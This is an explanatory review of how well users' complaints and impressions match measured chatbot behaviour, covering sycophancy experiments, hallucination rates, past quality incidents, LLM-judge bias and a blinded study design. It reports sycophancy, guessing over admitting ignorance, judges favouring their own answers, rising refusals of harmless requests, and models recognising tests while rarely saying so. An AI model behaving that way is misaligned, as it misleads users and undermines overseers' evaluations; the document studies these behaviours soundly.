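Testing whether users' impressions of candour are valid requires comparing them with what the models did. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closest to doing this. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, a "soft" version told to be supportive and disagree only gently, and a "hard" version told to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

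The researchers first tested the four versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three contested topics with one version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated it on five-point scales:

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
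|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that most often stood by its correct answers got the lowest ratings, and people trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. Among the other three versions, ratings had almost no relation to behaviour. The hard version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people did not rate it significantly differently from the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

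This does not mean that people prefer false answers, because the participants never saw the models' false answers on TruthfulQA. They discussed matters of opinion, which have no correct answers. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the models' tone as well as how much they agreed. The objective version may have been rated lower for the way it disagreed, which would fit the better ratings that Cheng and colleagues found for warm criticism. The experiment does show that good ratings from a short, friendly discussion give a developer very little evidence of whether a model will answer factual questions truthfully.

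Candour also includes admitting ignorance, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures with factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test. When a model doesn't answer a question correctly, it has either guessed or declined to answer, and the test's "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which it guessed. Leading models differ widely. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the longest reasoning. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

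A difference this large could still escape users. Suppose someone asks two models 100 factual questions, and each model doesn't know the answer to ten. A model with a rate of 59% would make up about six answers and say "I don't know" about four times, while one with a rate of 4% would say "I don't know" nearly every time. If the user checks one answer in ten, they will on average catch fewer than one of the six false answers. But they will see every "I don't know" without checking, and may conclude that the more candid model is less capable.

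Models with different rates can also give the same number of false answers. A model that knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses wrongly at six of the other ten has a rate of 60%. One that knows 40 and guesses wrongly at six of the other 60 has a rate of 10%. Both give six false answers. A user who finds them equally truthful would be right about the answers they received, even though the second model is far more candid about what it doesn't know. Neither the rate nor the number of false answers measures sycophancy, since a model that readily admits ignorance may still praise a bad business plan.

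No published study seems to have compared users' impressions of honesty with models' results on AA-Omniscience. Asking people to rank the four models above would provide little evidence, because a random ranking would be exactly right one time in 24. A convincing comparison would need many more models, and users who had asked them questions the models could not answer.

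## Checking complaints against measured behaviour

A wave of complaints that a chatbot has changed works rather like a smoke alarm. It can go off because of a fire or because of burnt toast, and it can stay silent during a fire. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Users complain | Users don't complain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's behaviour changed | Hit | Miss |
| It did not change | False alarm | Correct silence |

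Complaints are informative if they are much more common after real changes than at other times. Nobody knows how common they are in either case, partly because users complain constantly. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects one week of complaints from Reddit. Users wrote that Perplexity's answers had become lazy, that DeepSeek was weaker than before and that Claude had turned terse. These complaints may all be true, but with so many every week, some would coincide with a real change by chance.

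In a few cases, there is something independent to check the complaints against.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

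Before launching the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the chatbot. These users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said this was the wrong call.

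The user trial probably showed accurately what users liked, but not whether the model was sycophantic. People often like sycophantic replies, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the model's praise was deserved or just flattery. OpenAI had also started using the same kind of feedback in training, which it thinks helped make the model more sycophantic. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that counts them. No test before launch measured sycophancy directly.

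The expert testers were right that something was wrong with the update, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about harmless updates. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if the testers had disliked all of them, their warning about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

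OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so the first users to complain were not reacting to an announcement. Users who complained later may have heard about the flattery before they noticed it themselves.

### Faults behind complaints about Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose worse responses more often.

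The first fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common on 29 August, according to the status notes in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that it initially affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the share at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September.

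The first fault could have affected a much larger share of users than of requests. If it affected requests at random, someone who sent 20 requests would have had about a 15% chance of encountering it at least once in early August, and a 97% chance at the peak. Two people with the same subscription could therefore have had quite different experiences of Claude that month.

Anthropic credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the faults, which its own checks had missed for weeks, so the complaints did contain real information. But its claim that the reported problems were due to "infrastructure bugs alone" is stronger than the evidence allows. Some people complain about Claude in any month, and in early August the first fault affected less than 1% of requests to Sonnet 4, so a few of the complaints were presumably false alarms that coincided with the faults.

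Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand. So a user who wrote that Claude had got worse because the company was saving money may have noticed a real decline but mistaken its cause. Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see the server records.

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

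| Change | Period | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

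Anthropic doesn't say what share of users each change affected. It began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from its staff. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop on one test.

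None of these changes affected the API. A careful researcher who reran old prompts through the API would have found no decline and might have told the users they were imagining it. The complaint that "Claude got worse" was true of the product but not of the underlying model.

The reports of forgetfulness are better evidence of users' perceptiveness than the reports of lower intelligence. Nobody had told users about the bug, but Anthropic had told them in the product that it was lowering the default setting, so some of them may have expected worse answers and found them.

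### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In spring 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. Some believed a rumour that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) then gave the same prompts to OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4, and their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to prove the enthusiasts right.

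One task was to classify numbers as prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, with answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version mostly did not and answered in about four characters. However, GPT-4 improved on questions that required combining several facts, and the older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number task from 49.6% to 76.2%.

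Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, because a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. They also found that all 500 numbers tested in the first version of the paper were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version could really tell primes from composites, but the default guess had changed, and testing only primes made that change look like a large drop in ability.

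The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the paper, which added 500 composite numbers. Many of these were easy, so they may not fully answer the objection. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composite numbers are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out such numbers. A model that looked only at the last digit, calling these numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84%. The March version may not have worked this way, but its score isn't evidence that it could do more than check the last digit.

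The paper's programming test had a similar weakness. It counted an answer as a failure unless the whole answer ran as a program, so a few words of explanation around working code made the June version look worse.

The claim that GPT-4 had lost its abilities comes closest to a well-documented false alarm. Better testing removed most of the apparent support for it, although nobody showed that GPT-4 was as good as ever at everything. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining. The programmer Willison (2023) thought users were probably noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off.

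Still, someone whose favourite prompt stopped working in June had a real reason to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to hear that the model still has the ability but needs a new prompt to use it.

### Why the known cases are mostly hits

Most of these complaints turned out to be at least partly right, but that doesn't mean most complaints are. A company that finds a fault has something to explain and often customers to placate, while one that finds nothing has little reason to publish a long account, which angry users might not believe anyway.

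Refuting a complaint is also harder than confirming it. One fault in one product is enough to confirm a complaint, but to refute it, a tester would have to check the app, the API, the system prompt, the memory and the settings, and would need access to the old version. Complaints about GPT-5's coldness led to a blind comparison, but most waves of complaints don't lead to one.

An invented example shows how misleading the published cases could be. Suppose a chatbot changes noticeably in 10 weeks out of 100, and complaints surge in 8 of those weeks and in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 surges, or 31%, follow a real change. But if the company publishes accounts of 6 of those 8 surges and only 1 of the 18 false alarms, users will have been right in 6 of the 7 published cases, or 86%.

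Changes that users miss are even less visible, because nobody knows to investigate them. For example, a model might slowly become worse at admitting ignorance without anyone complaining.

### Rerunning the same prompts

A behavioural test suite is a fixed set of prompts with fixed rules for scoring the answers. Testers run it on each version of a model with the same settings and compare the scores. Unlike a complaint, the suite can show that the behaviour it covers has not changed.

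The test suite has to measure the behaviour users are complaining about. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 covered mathematics, programming and general usefulness, among other things, so good scores were little evidence about flattery. The suite also needs questions with opposite correct answers, as the dispute over prime numbers showed. A sycophancy test, for instance, should include good business plans as well as bad ones, because otherwise a model that condemns every plan will get a perfect score for candour. The suite should also be run in the product that people are complaining about, since tests through the API could not have found the faults in Claude Code.

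Finally, the tester needs the old version, or its saved answers. *When Better Means Less* (2026) draws on 2,310 answers collected from the last API version of GPT-4o and two chat versions of GPT-5 on 2 February 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI withdrew the older model. (One of the paper's affiliations is Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.) Scores on standard tests did not differ significantly, but the share of harmless requests that the models refused rose from 4.0% to 17.7%, and exclamation marks became up to 33 times rarer. The GPT-5 versions did better at staying engaged over several turns.

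Kirgis and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change even when the API version stays the same. Testers should therefore compare the new version's answers with saved ones and, if they still can, rerun the old version alongside the new one.

The variance formula implies that a test suite needs many different prompts as well as repeated runs. If an old version flatters the user in 20 of 200 answers, each to a different prompt, and a new version does so in 40, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven. With only 20 prompts and the same rates, the margin would be about 22 points, and the tester could not tell whether the rate of flattery had changed.

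### Human coders

Software can count words and exclamation marks, but someone has to judge whether an answer was sycophantic. One method is to give human coders a written definition with examples, and shuffled transcripts from both versions without names or dates. They mark each answer separately and don't know which version is expected to look worse.

At least two coders should mark the same transcripts, because one person's idea of flattery may be another's idea of encouragement. The simple rate of agreement can be deceptive when the behaviour is rare, so researchers often use a measure called kappa:

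*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 200 answers as sycophantic and agree on 90% of the 200. Only ten of the answers each coder marked were also marked by the other. If they had marked answers at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 82% (0.1² + 0.9²). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre.

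Good agreement among coders doesn't show that they are counting the right things. In *When Better Means Less*, five LLM judges applied a stricter definition of refusal than the automatic scoring did. They agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.72) but found refusal rates of 15.2% to 42.8%, while the automatic scoring found 4.0% to 17.7%. Refusal rates clearly rose from old to new models under both definitions, but neither set of figures is the true rate.

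### How LLM judges are biased

LLM judges are much cheaper than people and can mark thousands of answers in an afternoon. But they have biases too, some similar to those of human judges.

Judgements of a text can depend on the name attached to it (the label effect). Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts that the three models had written, with no names, true names or false names attached. False names moved the share of votes for "best post" by up to 50 percentage points and ratings of quality by up to 12. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 11% of the time when they carried its own name and 51% of the time when they carried Claude's. With only ten topics and three judges, the exact figures are uncertain.

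The effect seems smaller in newer models, at least with subtler labels. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three models from autumn 2026 to mark four human-written texts out of 10, and changed only the file name, for example to "Document_from_Claude". Each model marked each text 152 times under each name. Changing the name typically moved the average mark by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

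That average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the file name credited Claude rather than a rival, but scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. A tester therefore can't correct for the names by subtracting a fixed amount.

Removing the names does not make an LLM judge impartial. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as follows:

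*self-preference = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the model that wrote the answer*

If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own author puts it second, the score is +2. Because everyone is ranking the same answer, a model can't get a high score just by writing well. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. These are three of them:

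| Judge | Self-preference, in places | Comparisons in which it ranked its own answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The other judges also rated Claude Opus 5's answers highly and Qwen's poorly, so the last column alone doesn't show that Opus is the most biased of the three or that Qwen is modest.

On a sample of 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues also showed the judges the real names. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges may favour their own writing style, or they may apply the same standard for the content of a good medical answer when judging as when writing. The second would be fairly harmless if that standard were correct, but the researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions.

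Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a different pattern when they removed style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 written descriptions, then scored one another's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. That analysis excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar marks, but an analysis of all ten also found no significant self-preference. When a label described the choices as the judge's "own selection" instead of another model's, scores rose by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

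The two experiments are compatible if blind self-preference comes mostly from how a model writes, because Chae and colleagues gave the judges no text written by a model. This is only a likely explanation, since the experiments also differ in other ways. The medical experiment is closer to the situation of a tester with ordinary chatbot answers.

Answer length can also bias LLM judges. In the medical experiment, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher, after the researchers controlled for who had written it. If an update makes a chatbot briefer, an LLM judge may therefore rate it as less helpful even if the shorter answers contain everything the user needed. Using judges from several companies can reduce self-preference, but it won't remove a bias towards long answers that they all share. The tester should have people mark a sample of the same answers and look separately at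 the short ones.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. Testers can't rely on models to mention such suspicions. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the institute's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

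These were safety tests, and a request for feedback on a wedding speech probably looks less like a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave no differently. But a suite of obviously bad business plans, each with the same eager request for praise, is easy to recognise as a test. If a new version recognised it more often than the old one did, and became more candid whenever it did, its results would improve while users who bring their own plans might get as much flattery as before, or more. Using prompts from real conversations, with the users' permission, would make this less likely. If the suite and the complaints still disagree, the tester should not assume that the users are wrong.

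## How to design a blinded, repeated comparison

Suppose users of chatbot A say it is warmer and more candid than its competitor B. The study below would show how much of that impression comes from the models and how much from their names. It needs three groups of about 180 people, with each person taking part for around 90 minutes. Several parts of the procedure come from Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X*, which had about the same total number of participants.

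### The claim

The researchers first preregister the study by publishing what they will test, and how, before they collect any data. The claim needs to be specific, such as "When British adults ask for advice without knowing which model is which, they rate A's replies at least three points out of 100 higher than B's for both warmth and candour." "A is nicer than B" would be too vague to test.

Researchers also have to choose their main measure in advance, or they can later pick whichever one gives the result they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, people both rated and ranked the models, but their highest-rated model came first in their ranking only 68.8% of the time. Ratings are probably the better choice here, because they showed a small difference between the two most popular models that did not appear in the rankings.

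The claim about A has two halves. If the researchers count it as confirmed only when both halves are significant, they can test each at the usual 5% level. If they would report a success when either half is significant, they have two chances of a false alarm and need a correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's method, which here requires the smaller *p*-value to be below 2.5% before the other is tested at 5%.

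The researchers should also state in the plan which data they will discard. In *PRISM-X*, technical errors affected 6.7% of conversations, so a sensible rule is to drop both conversations in a pair if either fails. Some participants may also use software to complete the study for them. To detect this, Morabito and colleagues put a button on their pages that people couldn't see but automated browsers could press. They decided whom to exclude without knowing which description of the model each person had seen.

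### The prompts and the models

Three hundred people who will not take part in the study each donate a request they have sent to a chatbot, so that the models are compared on prompts from a wide range of users. Each participant then adds four prompts of their own to show how the models compare for the person judging them. These are included because vibe-testers mostly use tasks from their own work, and Itzhak and colleagues found that the choice of prompts can reverse the verdict.

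Half of the donated prompts should have a known right answer. For example, a user attaches a lease and writes, "My landlord can't raise the rent this year, can he?", when the lease allows it. In other prompts, the user should be right. A few should be unanswerable from the material provided, to test whether the model admits this.

The researchers use fixed versions of both models through the API, with the same system prompt and no memory. The apps are less suitable because they may switch models partway through a conversation, as ChatGPT has done with sensitive topics. However, results from the API may not hold for the apps.

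How much each model reasons before answering also has to stay fixed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful, then tested whether it declined to gain more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, the model declined about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. If A reasons at length and B doesn't, a difference in candour may come from the reasoning setting.

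Every conversation uses newly generated replies. Wang notes that a model's answers still vary by chance when testers fix the random seed, the number that starts the random draw. If everyone rated the same stored reply from A, and it happened to be unusually cold, that one reply would count hundreds of times. In this study, each donated prompt comes up about 11 times in the main comparisons.

### What a participant does

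Each participant goes through these steps:

1. They say how warm and how candid they expect six well-known chatbots to be, and how often they have used each. A and B are among the six, but the participant doesn't know which ones are in the study.
2. They write four opening messages of their own.
3. They make 13 comparisons over two sessions. In each one, both models get the same opening message, and the participant rates the two replies. They then continue each conversation for at least four more messages and rate the models again.
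4. After the last rating, participants who have not seen the models' names guess which models they were talking to. They also take a short ABX test, matching new replies to examples from each model.

The 13 comparisons are as follows:

| Number | Opening message | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The participant's own | A and B |
| 6 | Donated, half with a known answer | A and B |
| 2 | Donated | An identical pair (A twice or B twice) |
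| 1 | Donated, with a known answer | A, and a version of A told to agree with the user |

Participants rate warmth and candour on separate scales from 0 to 100 and say which model they prefer, with "no preference" as an option. The candour question should explain the term, for example by asking "How far did it tell you what was true and relevant, even if you might not want to hear it?" Half of the participants rate warmth first, and the other half rate candour first. Software counterbalances the models' positions and makes all random assignments, which keeps the study double-blind.

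The first ratings give the fairest comparison because both models have received the same input, which is why Kirk and colleagues asked people for their favourite opening reply. Later ratings are closer to ordinary use, but by then the participant may have written different things to the two models. Kirk and colleagues also gave the models new code names for each topic, so that an opinion formed on one topic would not carry over to the next.

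The version of A that always agrees tests whether participants can notice a lack of candour at all. Like the chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, it and ordinary A should share the same instructions on tone, so that they differ mainly in how much they agree with participants. If participants rate both versions as equally candid, the researchers can conclude very little from equal ratings for A and B.

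Human coders who have the correct answers, but not the models' names, then score the conversations about known facts. The study therefore measures both how candid the models were and how candid users thought they were.

The researchers leave the replies at their natural length, but they should check how much length matters. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Repeating the analysis while controlling for length would show whether A's advantage shrinks. Even if it does, the advantage could still be real, because a few extra sentences may be what makes A warm.

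### Crossing the real model with the shown name

The study uses the balanced placebo design, a method from drug research, to separate the effect of the models' behaviour from the effect of their names. In drug studies, some participants get the drug and others a placebo, and within each group some are told the truth about what they got and others are told the opposite. Researchers have used the design with alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and other substances (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005, *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*).

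One group of participants sees no model names, one sees the correct names and one sees the names swapped. Saraf and colleagues gave LLM judges the same three conditions. The names appear only after the participant has sent the opening message, so they can't influence that message.

The average warmth ratings might look like this:

| Real model | Shown as A | Shown as B | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
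| A | 70 | 62 | 65 |
| B | 64 | 56 | 59 |

An ordinary user sees each model under its own name and finds a gap of 14 points (70 − 56). Within each column, however, the real models differ by only 6 points. The other 8 points come from the names, since each row shows the same replies rated 8 points higher under A's name than under B's. The last column shows that A's name raises ratings by 5 points and B's name lowers them by 3.

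In this example the two effects add up, but they might not. Suppose B got only 54 when shown as A, because people who expect A's warmth find B's curt replies especially disappointing. A's name would then raise the ratings of A's replies and lower those of B's. With an interaction like this, the average effect of the name would be zero even though it changed the ratings of both models.

The identical pairs give a second estimate of the label effect, because in the two groups with names, one reply is labelled A and the other B.

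Morabito and colleagues found that names can also change how people write to a model. If A's name adds 8 points after the opening replies and 12 at the end, part of the increase may come from what participants wrote in between. The expectations from step 1 allow a further check. If the names work through expectations, the label effect should be largest for people who expected the biggest difference between A and B.

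### Deception and debriefing

Researchers can hide the models' names without lying, by telling participants that they will not learn until the end which models they used, but swapping the names requires a lie. Even the group with "correct" names sees false ones in the identical pairs. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction between blinded drug trials, which withhold information, and the balanced placebo design, in which researchers tell some people something false.

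Miller and colleagues recommend "authorized deception". In the consent form, researchers tell participants that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end. They also tell participants that an independent ethics committee has checked the form's account of the main risks. People can then decide whether to accept being deceived, without knowing what the deception is.

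Forewarned participants may distrust the names, which would make the label effect look smaller than it is in everyday use. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Holmes and Bennett in which some students were told that psychologists occasionally deceive participants. These students reacted to a false threat of electric shocks in the same way as the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because a warning about occasional deception is much weaker than a warning about deception in this particular study.

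In a blinded chatbot comparison, unlike a pill trial, a participant who thinks they are confiding in B may be sending their messages to the company that makes A. Someone who trusts only one of these companies has good reason to object, so the consent form should list every company that may receive the messages.

The American Psychological Association's rules, as Miller and colleagues quote them, require researchers to explain a deception as early as is feasible and to let people withdraw their data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), participants saw a written explanation before they received their completion code, and were paid even if they withdrew. In a blinded comparison, the explanation should identify which model wrote each reply. Otherwise participants might continue to attribute one model's replies to the other.

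Withdrawals can also distort the results. If the people most fooled by the swapped names are also the most annoyed and withdraw, the remaining data will understate the label effect. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

### The mixed model

The ratings are not independent, because each person gives many of them and the same prompts come up again and again. The researchers can allow for this with a mixed model, a statistical model in which some effects are fixed and others vary at random from one person or prompt to another:

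*rating = baseline + model + label + model × label + order + user + user × model + prompt + prompt × model + noise*

Suppose that a participant gives one of A's replies 80 for warmth. In the invented example, that rating might break down like this:

| Term | What it stands for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The average rating without names | 62 |
| Model | Half of the 6-point gap between the models (B would get −3) | +3 |
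| Label | The effect of seeing A's name instead of no name | +5 |
| Model × label | Any extra effect of the name on this model in particular | 0 |
| Order | The advantage of coming first | +1 |
| User | This person gives high ratings to everything | +10 |
| User × model | This person sees a gap 4 points larger than average, half of which goes to A | +2 |
| Prompt | This prompt gets colder replies from both models | −5 |
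| Prompt × model | The gap is 2 points smaller on this prompt | −1 |
| Noise | Everything else, including a lucky reply or a good mood | +3 |

The first five terms are fixed effects, whose values the researchers want to know. The user and prompt terms are random effects. The researchers don't need to know how generous a particular participant is, but the analysis has to allow for how other participants and prompts would have differed. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the prompts don't have to be a perfectly random sample for this, as long as the researchers could have chosen others.

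The "user × model" term is easy to forget. Suppose that users rate A 6 points warmer than B on average, with a standard deviation of 8 between users. Nearly a quarter of them would then find B warmer. Without this term, the analysis treats ten comparisons by one user who finds A much warmer as ten separate pieces of evidence that people in general find A warmer, and the margin of error comes out too small. Leaving out "prompt × model" causes the same problem with repeated comparisons on a prompt that happens to suit A.

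The effect of a name may also vary from prompt to prompt, perhaps because some replies are more ambiguous than others. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, recommends including this variation in the model when testing an interaction, if each combination has several observations. Here each donated prompt appears three or four times in each group, which is just about enough.

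*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) analysed chatbot ratings in a similar way, using random effects for both raters and statements instead of a majority vote. The random effects also show how much of the disagreement comes from the raters and how much from the statements.

### How many people and prompts

The preference question determines the size of the study, because a choice between two replies contains less information than two ratings out of 100. Suppose that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of 55% for A, compared with 50% if people have no overall preference. If every judgement were independent, they would need:

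*n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780*

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single choice if choices split 50:50, and the square root is the standard deviation if they don't. The 0.05 is the difference to detect.

But ten judgements by one person are worth less than ten by different people. If any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the required number grows by this factor:

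*1 + (judgements per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9*

That makes about 1,490 judgements, or about 150 people making ten each. Asking each person for 20 would reduce the number of people only to about 115 and make each session much longer. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.3, the study would need about 290 people making ten judgements each. A pilot can help to estimate the correlation, though Morabito and colleagues, who ran one with 18 people, warn that estimates from so few are noisy.

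So far the calculation assumes that every judgement is about a different prompt. If people share prompts, and two judgements on the same prompt also have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of A's share of the choices is roughly:

*0.25 × (0.1 / people + 0.1 / prompts + 0.8 / judgements)*

With ten judgements per person, the chance of detecting the 55% preference is then:

| Different prompts | With 150 people | With unlimited people |
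|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 29% |
| 100 | 57% | 89% |
| 300 | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,500 | 80% | Nearly 100% |

With only 20 prompts, recruiting a million people would hardly help. They would measure very precisely how A compares with B on those prompts, but 20 prompts can easily favour one model by chance. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit in psychology experiments.

An experiment with too few test items can miss a real effect even if it has many participants. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) estimated the statistical power of online experiments on how people produce language. For one effect, 45 participants were enough with 90 test items, but with 20 items the chance of detecting it stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

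In the study of A and B, each of a participant's own prompts appears once and each donated prompt appears a few times, so a study with 150 people would have a 78% chance of detecting the preference. Ties reduce that chance, and people declared them in about one in ten comparisons in HUMAINE. With 180 people per group, the chance is slightly above 80% even with ties. At £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, the 540 participants would cost just under £10,000.

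Label effects are harder to detect because they require a comparison between groups. With 180 people in each group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, such as 57% choosing A with the correct names and 50% with the names swapped. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many people and prompts.

### Reading the results

A non-significant result does not show that there is no difference. Kaplan recommends also reporting how large a difference is consistent with the data. If researchers have decided that a three-point gap in warmth would matter, and the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1 to +2 points, they can say the gap is smaller than that. If the interval runs from −1 to +6, they can't tell whether the gap is large enough to matter.

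In the table below, "no" means the study has ruled out any difference large enough to matter. "Told apart" refers to the ABX test, and "preference" means overall preference with the names hidden.

| Told apart? | Label effect? | Preference? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | People notice a real difference and on the whole like one model better |
| Yes | No | No | People notice a real difference, but neither model is the general favourite |
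| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both the behaviour and the names matter, and the ratings show how much each contributes |
| Yes | Yes | No | People notice a real difference, but any general favourite owes its lead to its name |
| No | Yes | No | The differences that people report between these versions come from the names |
| No | No | No | Neither the behaviour nor the names explain the reports, so settings, memory or different prompts may |
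| No | Yes or no | Yes | The results conflict, and the researchers should look for a fault |

A conflict like the one in the last row could arise because the ABX test is harder than choosing a favourite, so people may fail it and still have a real preference. A technical fault could also cause it, such as one model's replies always loading faster. If people in the group without names also favour one side in the identical pairs, a fault in the position or order of the replies is more likely.

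The table doesn't show what kind of difference people notice. To find out, the researchers need the warmth and candour ratings from the group that didn't see the models' names. If A scores 6 points higher for warmth and the same for candour, the claim about A is right about warmth but wrong about candour.

For candour, researchers also have the coders' scores. If the coders find A more candid but participants rate the two models equally, A's users are right that it is more candid, but participants couldn't detect this from a few conversations. If participants rate A as more candid but the coders find no difference, participants may have mistaken a blunt or confident tone for honesty.

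### Months of use

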